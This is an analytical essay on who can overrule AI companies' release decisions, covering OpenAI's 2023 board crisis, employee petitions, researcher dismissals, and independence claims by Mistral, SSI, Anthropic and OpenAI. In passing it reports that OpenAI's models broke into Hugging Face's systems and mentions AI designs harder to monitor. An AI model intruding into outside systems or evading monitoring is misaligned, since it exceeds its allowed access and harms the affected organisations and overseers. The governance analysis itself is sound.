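In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. It said they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or hearing his side, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

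The review is the best public evidence on the directors' reasons, but OpenAI did not release the full report (Magzter's *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation*), and the board that commissioned it was created by the deal that brought Altman back. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) still describes the dismissal as "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". The two accounts overlap, because directors who cannot trust what the chief executive tells them cannot oversee safety properly, even if they have no complaint about any particular model.

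The episode shows that an indirect override, in which the board replaces the person who decides, can fail even when the law plainly allows it. It does not show that staff would defeat a board that ordered a model held back, because no model launch was in dispute that week. A direct override may be easier to use because it affects staff less. Delaying one model for two months would hardly have made 747 people threaten to leave, and OpenAI's managers accepted both delays its safety committee later requested.

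### The launch the board read about on Twitter

Directors cannot use a direct override to stop a launch they do not know about. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that nobody had told the board in advance and that its members learned of it from Twitter.

Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, replied that the company was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and he cited WilmerHale's findings. He and another director, Larry Summers, later wrote in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. They do not appear to have disputed how the board learned of the release.

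Their defence is partly reasonable, since few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular, and a company cannot ask its directors to approve every new interface for an old model. But the launch started a race among AI companies, and a rule requiring notice only of more capable models would not have covered it. A board that wants to control releases needs to hear about new products as well as new models.

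Employees usually know about a rushed launch long before directors do. In spring 2024, some of OpenAI's safety staff felt pressed to rush tests of GPT-4o to meet a May launch date, which the company kept. Managers had sent invitations to the launch party before testing began, according to three people cited in the Sun Journal. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners", but another representative acknowledged that the safety review was done in a single week, which was "just not the best way to do it", according to The Verge.

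### Amoral drift

"Amoral drift" is the theory that a company founded for a social purpose will gradually start pursuing profit, because the people it depends on want profit. The economists Hart and Zingales introduced the term in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), where they applied it to companies with many small shareholders.

Suppose that a company can earn $100 million cleanly, or $150 million while doing $60 million of damage to other people. A shareholder who gives that damage a weight of λ, between 0 and 1, compared with profit will vote for the clean choice if:

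100 > 150 − 60λ

This requires a λ above 5/6, so the shareholder must care about the damage nearly as much as about money. Suppose all the shareholders care this much, and a buyer who cares only about money offers $120 million for the company. If the buyer gets a majority, the remaining shareholders will have to sell at a lower price. Each shareholder knows that one small holding will not decide the outcome, so each feels little responsibility and sells. The buyer then switches to the dirty choice and makes $30 million. Directors who foresee this may make the switch themselves to keep their jobs.

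The process does not work in reverse, because a buyer who wanted to clean up the dirty company would have to pay at least $150 million for a business that would then earn $100 million.

Hart and Zingales acknowledge that American takeover law has since made hostile bids difficult, though they think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they must maximise the share price. The argument also depends on how shareholders reason, because one who asks what would happen if everybody sold might refuse the offer. ProMarket connects this possibility with Kant's ethics. Hostile bids are an even weaker explanation for AI companies, since neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's voting structure would let a hostile buyer take control.

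*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but gave shares to employees and technology suppliers, whom it calls "superstakeholders". An unhappy ordinary shareholder can only sell, but engineers and a cloud provider can halt the company by leaving.

#### Do shares make employees favour profit?

An employee paid only a salary wants a stable employer. Owning shares as well gives the employee a large gain if a risky strategy succeeds, and if it fails, the employee can lose no more on the shares than they are worth.

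The best objection comes from Hart and Zingales' own model, in which people act on their values when they feel responsible. An engineer who tested an AI system and found it dangerous has much more reason to feel responsible for its release than someone who owns a few shares, so staff should resist drift better than shareholders do. The argument is weaker for a mass letter, because the 700th person to sign has little effect on the result.

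#### Does the threat to leave always favour profit?

The theory assumes that people who want profit can take their skills to a company with fewer restrictions, but cautious people can leave too. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built one of its strongest competitors. Fried and Reiter count departures after the 2023 crisis as a further loss for safety, because OpenAI lost cautious researchers and gained rivals. They include Murati among those researchers, although she had worked for Altman's return.

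A mass departure also needs an employer that can hire everyone at once. Microsoft could offer to hire 770 people in 2023, but moving the staff of a much larger company in a weekend would be harder.

#### Will investors avoid a company with strict limits?

Tallarita expects a company that firmly rules out putting profit first to lose funding to companies that leave the question open. Yet OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 while a nonprofit controlled it, and the public bought about $94 billion of Anthropic stock that November even though a trust elects most of its directors.

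Investors may have accepted these limits because they do not expect them to cost much. Fried and Reiter stress that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can end the trust, a power they call a "kill switch". A better test would be whether investors still wanted the shares after the trust or OpenAI's safety committee had blocked something very profitable.

#### Do directors who favour the mission always lose?

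In 2023, three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats, and most of the new directors came from senior positions in business and government. But if drift is happening, it is not steady, because OpenAI's nonprofit has since accepted binding safety duties and appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, to its board, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

Fried and Reiter object that directors who guard a mission can do too much, whereas critics usually worry that they will do too little. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and the decision cost Unilever a great deal. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice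 cream there, which secured the sales the directors had wanted to end.

Fried and Reiter think that OpenAI's directors did something similar in 2023, and they favour a kill switch because it discourages such mistakes. But it also discourages trustees from blocking a dangerous and profitable launch. Whether a kill switch is a good idea depends on whether those mistakes are worse than failing to block such a launch. Unilever's investors lost billions, but a catastrophic model release could harm people who aren't investors.

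#### Paying staff for safety

If employees' shares are the problem, companies could tie them to safety. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests giving employees more shares after three years if the company has met its safety goals, and fewer if it has had accidents. It suggests having an outside body like Anthropic's trust judge the results rather than the board, because a board that had drifted from its mission could set easy goals. Three years is too short for dangers that might take ten to appear, but few people would accept a job that made them wait ten years for part of their pay.

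A company could instead borrow money and pay its staff in cash. One proposal is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, making everyone else's shares worth less. But lenders willing to accept a low return for a good cause are unlikely to provide the tens of billions of dollars that an AI company needs.

Tallarita doubts that any such design can be enough. According to Board Agenda (2023), he wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that governments would have to regulate catastrophic risks, because nobody may be able to switch off an AI system that is already out of control.

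### The *Pacing the Frontier* petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Korbak and colleagues report 394 signers from OpenAI, about a third of the total.

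| | Staff letter, November 2023 | *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees | More than 1,200 people at several companies |
| Addressed to | OpenAI's board | The United States government |
| Request | Resign and reinstate Altman | Help to develop ways of slowing AI |
| Threat | Resignation | None |

Some senior managers supported the petition. Dario Amodei signed it, as did Pachocki, who had quit over Altman's dismissal in 2023 and was now OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman did not sign (The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*), but he told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios (2026). An employee therefore risked little by signing, and the number of signatures is weak evidence of how many would oppose a launch their own managers wanted.

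The request to government also suited people who own shares. A company that slows down alone can lose customers to its rivals, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no company could risk doing so. If every company slows down, an employee's shares may lose some value, but the employer keeps its place in the market.

### The dismissals of October 2026

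OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang says she coined the term "pacing", which the petition made popular. The first reports, including Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026), appeared by 2 October and alleged that some material had gone to an outside safety organisation.

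OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what each of them had done.

The researchers gave their own account in their open letter, and Korbak added to his on X:

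- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, an independent evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation, and he tried to follow them as they then stood. In a post on X that Chan reported, Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal. He also said that talking to METR was his job.
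- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning readable by humans. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end it. She says that she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

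All three deny leaking a story about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote on X that he believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

The researchers may have broken a policy while sincerely believing that their work allowed it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the rules were clear at the time, and OpenAI could help to settle this by publishing the rules, even if it withholds the evidence. An AI company has to protect its secrets, and an outside evaluator can receive more information than it needs. But two of the three cases concern contact with outsiders who were working on safety, so other employees may now avoid such contact even when it is permitted. That would give OpenAI's managers more control over what outside evaluators learn before a launch.

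### Resignations over safety

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI broke up their Superalignment team. Fan and Nguyen refer to a "superalignment defection". At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led a team researching safeguards, resigned in February 2026. In a public letter, he described how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of releasing a particular unsafe model.

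None of these resignations is known to have stopped a release. They may even weaken the next objection. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers would refuse to work on a launch they considered unsafe. If 15 of them resign in protest, only 15 of the remaining 85 would refuse, or 18% instead of 30%.

A resignation can still help by informing people who do have legal power. OpenAI once made this difficult, because departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign in 2024 although the shares were most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public. That June, current and former employees published a letter about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested that they made so few specific claims because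 of their agreements with the company.

Former employees had more effect in 2025. Twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them contribute to Elon Musk's lawsuit, and others joined an appeal to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Fortune reported. OpenAI soon agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. The attorneys general were already reviewing OpenAI's restructuring plan, so nobody can say how much the former employees influenced the decision, but their appeal went to officials who could block the plan.

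### When employees will defend the mission

Employees' shares give them more reason to oppose a demand when it would cost the company more. If an employee holds $3 million of stock and a three-month delay would lower the share price by 2%, the employee would lose $60,000 on paper. A dispute that could destroy the company puts the full $3 million at risk. Staff can therefore be a useful check on a rushed launch and still oppose a board that wants to stop development for years.

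Employees also have to know about the danger, be hard to replace and act together. A company can dismiss three researchers far more easily than 747 employees. In 2023 nearly everyone could agree on a simple demand that also protected their shares. A dispute over test results would probably divide the staff, because most employees would not have seen the evidence and the experts might disagree.

A stock market listing could make employees more independent by making it easier to sell their shares. An employee who has sold most of their shares loses less by supporting a delay to a release and can afford to resign, though shares they have yet to receive still give them a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's employees also have a limited vote, which may let them take sides in a dispute over the board without threatening to leave.

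## How to test a founder's claim of independence

An independence claim is a statement by a company or its founder that some outside party cannot dictate its decisions. The claim can be true of shareholders but not of other parties. Investors have little power to overrule a founder with 60% of the votes, but that founder may still depend on a single chip supplier, or on engineers who could all leave for the same rival.

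### The procedure

The first step is to establish whom the founder claims to be independent of, and for which decision. A founder who tells reporters that nobody controls the company might mean that no investor has a majority of the votes, that the company is not for sale, or that it would refuse a customer's demand for an early launch. Each of these claims requires different evidence. It also helps to check ordinary launches, the publication of a model's weights and the sale of the company separately, because an investor may have a veto over one and no say in the others.

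Next, list everyone the company depends on, including large investors, suppliers, distributors, staff and governments, and ask four questions about each:

1. Can it block the release?
2. Can it replace the person who decides?
3. Can it withhold something the company needs?
4. Can it change the rules that the decider follows?

Someone can override a release decision directly by blocking the release, or indirectly by replacing the decision-maker or changing the rules. Withholding cash or chips doesn't give anyone a legal say in the decision, but OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that threatening to quit could defeat a board with legal authority.

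The third step is to find a document that proves each answer.

| Power | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Block a release | Safety policy, investor contracts, agreements with regulators |
| Replace the decider | Charter, trust agreement, voting agreement, list of shareholders |
| Withhold something essential | Supply, licence and loan contracts, and the risks listed in a prospectus |
| Change the rules | Amendment clauses in the charter, the trust agreement and the safety policy |

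Delaware sells copies of company charters to anyone, and American companies that list their shares must file a prospectus that anyone can read for free. A press release is weaker evidence because the company chooses what to put in it. A news report based on unnamed sources is weaker still, although it may be the only evidence about a private contract.

The fourth step is to mark what is secret. Public documents often reveal that a secret one exists. Anthropic's charter, for example, took its definition of "Founders" from the unpublished Voting Agreement, so loops inferred that the agreement was already in force. The right entry for whether such a document contains a veto is "unknown", because "yes" or "no" would assume knowledge of its contents.

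The last test is to compare the documents with what the company has done. The most useful cases are those in which the company went against what an outside party wanted, even though refusing was expensive. A lack of open disputes proves little, since managers may have given an investor what it wanted before it had to ask. Stokel-Walker draws a similar distinction between having a legal right to intervene and using it.

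### Why percentages mislead

A shareholder's power to replace the decider depends on how often their votes change the result, not just on how many shares they own. For example, a holder with 30% of the votes does not necessarily have 30% of the power.

The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965, measures this. To calculate it, list every group of shareholders that could vote together and win. A holder is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that holder's votes. If c is the number of winning groups to which a holder is critical, the index for holder i among n holders is:

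cᵢ / (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

Suppose that three shareholders, A, B and C, have 45%, 30% and 25% of the votes.

| Group | Votes | Critical holders if a majority wins | Critical holders if two-thirds wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 75% | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 70% | A and C | A and C |
| B and C | 55% | B and C | The group loses |
| A, B and C | 100% | None | A |

Under majority rule, each holder is critical to two groups, so each has an index of one-third. C has as much power as A, with little more than half as many votes. If the company needs two-thirds of the votes to change its charter, A is critical to three groups and the others to one each. A then has 60% of the power over that decision and the others have 20% each. The same shareholdings can therefore give someone different amounts of power over different decisions.

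Under majority rule, if A had 50.1% of the votes, A would be critical to every winning group and nobody else would be critical to any, so A's index would be 100%. The company that holds Anthropic's Class F share is in this position in the general vote. Whenever that company's members agree on how to vote, the other shareholders have an index of zero despite holding 49.9% of the votes.

Power also depends on how the other shares are divided. If A has 45% and 55 other people have 1% each, at least 51 of those 55 would have to unite to outvote A, and A's power index is more than 99.9%. Knowing that an investor owns 45% of an AI company is therefore little guide to the investor's power without knowing who owns the rest.

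The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real shareholders have allies. Seven co-founders direct Anthropic's Class F share with one vote each, so each has an index of 14.3%. If Dario and Daniela Amodei always voted together, their joint index would be 33.3%, compared with a total of 28.6% when they vote separately. The index of each of the other five would fall to 13.3%.

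More seriously, the index covers only votes. A chip supplier with no shares has an index of zero even if the company could not train a model without it. The index also doesn't measure who can call a vote or who knows a launch is coming. Since shareholders don't normally vote on launches, the index can help answer the questions about replacing people and changing rules, but not the other two.

### Mistral and European independence

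Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded the AI developer Mistral in Paris in 2023. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told Fortune (2025) that every region of the world had to take part in AI "with some level of independence from the American players". In September 2025, the Dutch company ASML, which makes chip-making machines, led a funding round for Mistral. The announcement on the website of Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution, said the round "reaffirms the company's independence". A year later, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* described growing demand for "performance with control, choice and independence".

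These are different claims. Mensch was talking about the dependence of Europe and other regions on American AI companies, and Mistral's 2026 announcement was mainly about customers who want control over the models they use. Only the 2025 announcement was about Mistral's own freedom to decide.

The claim about customers is the easiest to support. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and a customer who runs one on its own computers can keep using it whatever Mistral or a foreign government decides later. Customers who use Mistral's models through its cloud service do not have this protection. It became more valuable in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models. A Reuters article carried by Euronext described the order as a sign of how urgent technological independence had become for Europe.

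#### Who owns Mistral

Testing whether funders can dictate Mistral's releases requires knowing what they own. ASML (2025) announced an investment of €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. Mistral's three founders, Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, then had at least 8% each, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mistral’s Three Founders Become First AI Billionaires in France* (2025).

In September 2026, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. The new shares therefore came to at most one-seventh of the company. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, but Mistral named 22 other participants, so Samsung must have bought less than one-seventh.

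Mistral did not publish the size of anyone's stake. If all the money raised went to new shares and ASML had bought none, its stake would have fallen from 11% to about 9.4%. ASML did take part, and investing roughly €330 million would have kept its stake at 11%. If the founders neither bought nor sold shares, their combined stake would have fallen from at least 24% to about 21%. That would leave them well short of a voting majority, unless their shares carry extra votes.

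The table applies the four questions to the main parties. The second column of answers assumes one vote per share.

| Party | Block a launch | Replace the chief executive | Withhold something essential | Change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three founders | Probably, as managers | Not without allies | Their own work | Unknown |
| ASML | No known right | Not without allies | Money in a later round | No known right |
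| Samsung | No known right | Not without allies | Money in a later round | No known right |
| Nvidia | No known right | Not without allies | Chips | No known right |
| European Commission | Can seek a restriction or recall in the EU | No | Money in a later round, through a fund | Can propose new EU laws |

According to ASML's press release, the company received a seat on Mistral's Strategic Committee, which gives it "an advisory role" in decisions about strategy and technology. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, took the seat. He can therefore learn about Mistral's plans and argue against them, but the seat does not appear to give him a veto.

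The Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, and its Scaleup Europe Fund helped lead Mistral's 2026 funding round (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The investment firm EQT manages the fund, so Commission officials probably do not decide how it uses its shares. Even so, a regulator that has money in a European AI company and wants it to succeed might hesitate to order it to withdraw its best model.

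#### What remains secret

Mistral's articles of association, the French equivalent of a charter, would show whether some shares carry more votes than others. They are a good place to start because French companies file them in a public register. However, vetoes are often in shareholder agreements, which are usually private. The announcements from ASML and Mistral don't mention a veto, but they don't rule one out.

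Knowing who appointed each director would also help. Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025) identified one board member, Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, as a "co-founding advisor". His long connection with the founders might make him sympathetic to them, but one director's sympathies are not enough to show who controls the board.

A stock market listing would probably answer most of these questions. In January 2025 Mensch said that Mistral was "not for sale" and that a listing was "of course" the plan, according to Fortune (2025). By September 2026 the company's finance chief had said that the timing was "still up in the air" and that there were no current discussions about a listing.

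#### What Mistral has done

In February 2024, Mistral released its strongest model at the time, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It also announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million and sold access to the model through its Azure cloud. Critics in Europe complained that Mistral had presented itself as an open alternative to American companies and was now working with one of them. Mistral had its own reasons to charge for its best model, so the timing does not prove that Microsoft asked it to keep the weights private.

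No single funder is known to control Mistral's releases, and no investor is publicly known to have forced it to launch a model or hold one back. This supports a modest claim of independence, but not independence from American companies in general. Mistral's investors include Nvidia, Salesforce Ventures and funds managed by BlackRock, and by January 2025 it was distributing its models through Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. Nvidia matters most because Mistral also uses its chips, and the American government can restrict their export.

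### Safe Superintelligence and commercial pressure

Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, soon after he left OpenAI. Its only goal is to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. On its website, SSI promised "no distraction" from product cycles and a business model that would keep safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

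The claim means that customers and investors who want quick revenue cannot make SSI launch a model before it is ready. The word "short-term" limits it considerably, because investors could press for profits after five years without contradicting it. The promise also rests on a business model, which managers can change much more easily than a charter. When SSI was founded, Hetzner (2024) pointed out that it had not revealed whether it would cap investors' profits, as OpenAI did at the time.

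#### Who has paid for SSI

SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, and $2 billion in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. The investment firm Greenoaks led the second round, and Alphabet and Nvidia took part. Nvidia invested again in July 2026, an investment SSI called "substantial" without disclosing the amount (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

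Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. The three reported investments add up to $8 billion, so at least one of these figures must be slightly wrong.

If the first two valuations included the new money and Nvidia bought in at a $32 billion valuation before its investment, outside investors would own roughly 35% of SSI, and founders and staff would own the other 65%. With one vote per share, the investors could not then replace the board on their own. But Nvidia may have paid a different price, early investors may have negotiated extra rights, and SSI has not published how the founders' and employees' shares are divided. It is therefore still unknown who controls the board.

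#### Who could put pressure on SSI

Customers cannot pressure SSI to release a model, because it had no product or revenue when Nvidia invested. This is the strongest part of SSI's claim of independence. An ordinary AI company that delays a model disappoints paying customers, who may leave.

The same fact makes SSI more dependent on investors. A company with revenue can pay at least some of its own bills, but SSI needs outside money whenever it runs short. It plans to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, which will probably make it run short sooner unless Nvidia is supplying the chips on generous terms. An investor could then make a launch a condition of the next payment, even without a formal veto.

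Google and Nvidia both invest in SSI and supply its computing power. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, and the new agreement gives it access to a large amount of Nvidia's best hardware. Having two suppliers should make it harder for either to threaten SSI, but moving software between the two kinds of chip takes time. Nvidia saw some of SSI's closely guarded research before investing, so it knows more than most outsiders about how close the lab is to a product.

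SSI has no known public safety policy that says who approves a launch. Sutskever presumably decides, and he could change the "straight-shot" plan without amending any published document. If SSI is a Delaware company, as most American start-ups are, its charter should at least show which classes of shares elect directors. Its contracts with Nvidia and Google will probably stay secret unless it lists its shares.

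#### Whether the promise has held

So far, SSI's conduct supports its claim of independence. It had gone two years without selling anything when Nvidia invested, and it reportedly rejected Meta's offer to buy it in 2025. Meta then hired SSI's chief executive, Daniel Gross, which shows that a rival can hire away essential people from a lab without owning any of it.

The evidence of investor pressure is thin. Globes reported in August 2026, without giving a source, that some investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. In the same article, an investor said SSI would launch its first model by early the following week. No launch appears to have followed. Whether the investor was wrong or SSI postponed the launch, the article does not show that investors were getting what they wanted.

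Nvidia made a similar agreement in March 2026 with Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, which trained its first model on Nvidia hardware and released it that July. This precedent will be relevant if SSI launches something in early 2027, though Murati may well have planned the July release before Nvidia invested.

SSI has kept its promise while investors were eager to fund it. The promise will be harder to keep when SSI needs more money but considers its model unfinished, and no public document would protect the promise then.

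### Anthropic and OpenAI under the same questions

Anthropic and OpenAI have published far more about who can overrule whom. Anthropic claims that its trustees are independent of its managers and investors, and OpenAI claims that a nonprofit controls its business. The table shows the results of testing both claims on an ordinary model launch.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate |
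| Who can block the launch? | The board, and the trust in some cases that rest on marginal risk | The board, or the nonprofit's safety committee |
| Can an investor block it? | No known right | No known right over ordinary launches |
| Who can replace the chief executive? | The board, with four of seven directors chosen by the trust | The board, which the nonprofit appoints |
| Who can withhold something essential? | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and staff | Microsoft, other funders and staff |
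| Who can change the safety policy? | The board, after consulting the trust | Chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the change |
| Which documents prove it? | Prospectus, charter, trust agreement and safety policy | Agreements with two states, charter and safety policy |
| What is still secret? | Revenue targets in Google's funding, and whether a voting agreement still binds the trust | The safety committee's contract and the 2024 resolution on its authority |
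| What has tested it? | Refused two military uses in 2026 and lost the Pentagon as a customer | Reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 after staff threatened to leave |

Both companies have good grounds to claim that no investor can order a launch. It is harder for them to claim that nobody outside can put serious pressure on them, because each needs computing power that only a few companies can supply.

The table also shows why a claim of independence should specify whom the company is independent from. The founders' special voting share protects Anthropic from its investors but not from its founders, so a reader worried about investors and a reader worried about founders could reasonably reach opposite judgements from the same documents.

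Documents also cannot show how the people who hold these powers will behave. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that giving five trustees such important choices was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". OpenAI's safety committee likewise depends on the character of its directors.

### What governance ratings measure

Published ratings are quicker to check, but they measure something other than a founder's independence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine AI companies in six areas, including "Governance & Accountability". In that area, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index does not cover SSI.

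Seven outside reviewers set the grades, using 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), they relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, along with a survey that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. Reviewers therefore have little to credit when a company discloses little. Missing survey answers do not fully explain the grades, since Z.ai answered and still failed on governance, while Alibaba did not answer and passed.

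Only four of the indicators concern governance. In the 2025 editions, most of these covered how a company treats whistleblowers, and one covered its structure and legal mandate. Whistleblower protection is important, but it does not show whether the board has the power to stop a dangerous launch.

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F, although they differ in who can overrule the chief executive. SpaceX owns xAI, one founder controls nearly every vote at DeepSeek, and Mistral has more than 20 investors and no publicly known controlling shareholder.

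OpenAI also received a lower grade than Anthropic, even though OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power over an ordinary launch than Anthropic's trust does. The reviewers may have had good reasons to prefer Anthropic's governance overall, but the letter grade does not separate those reasons from the question of who controls releases.

The ratings are most useful for showing which companies publish enough for someone to test their claims. They can also go out of date quickly. The Future of Life Institute published these grades in July 2026, three months before Anthropic's prospectus set out the terms of the founders' special voting share, so Anthropic's B for governance could not reflect those terms.
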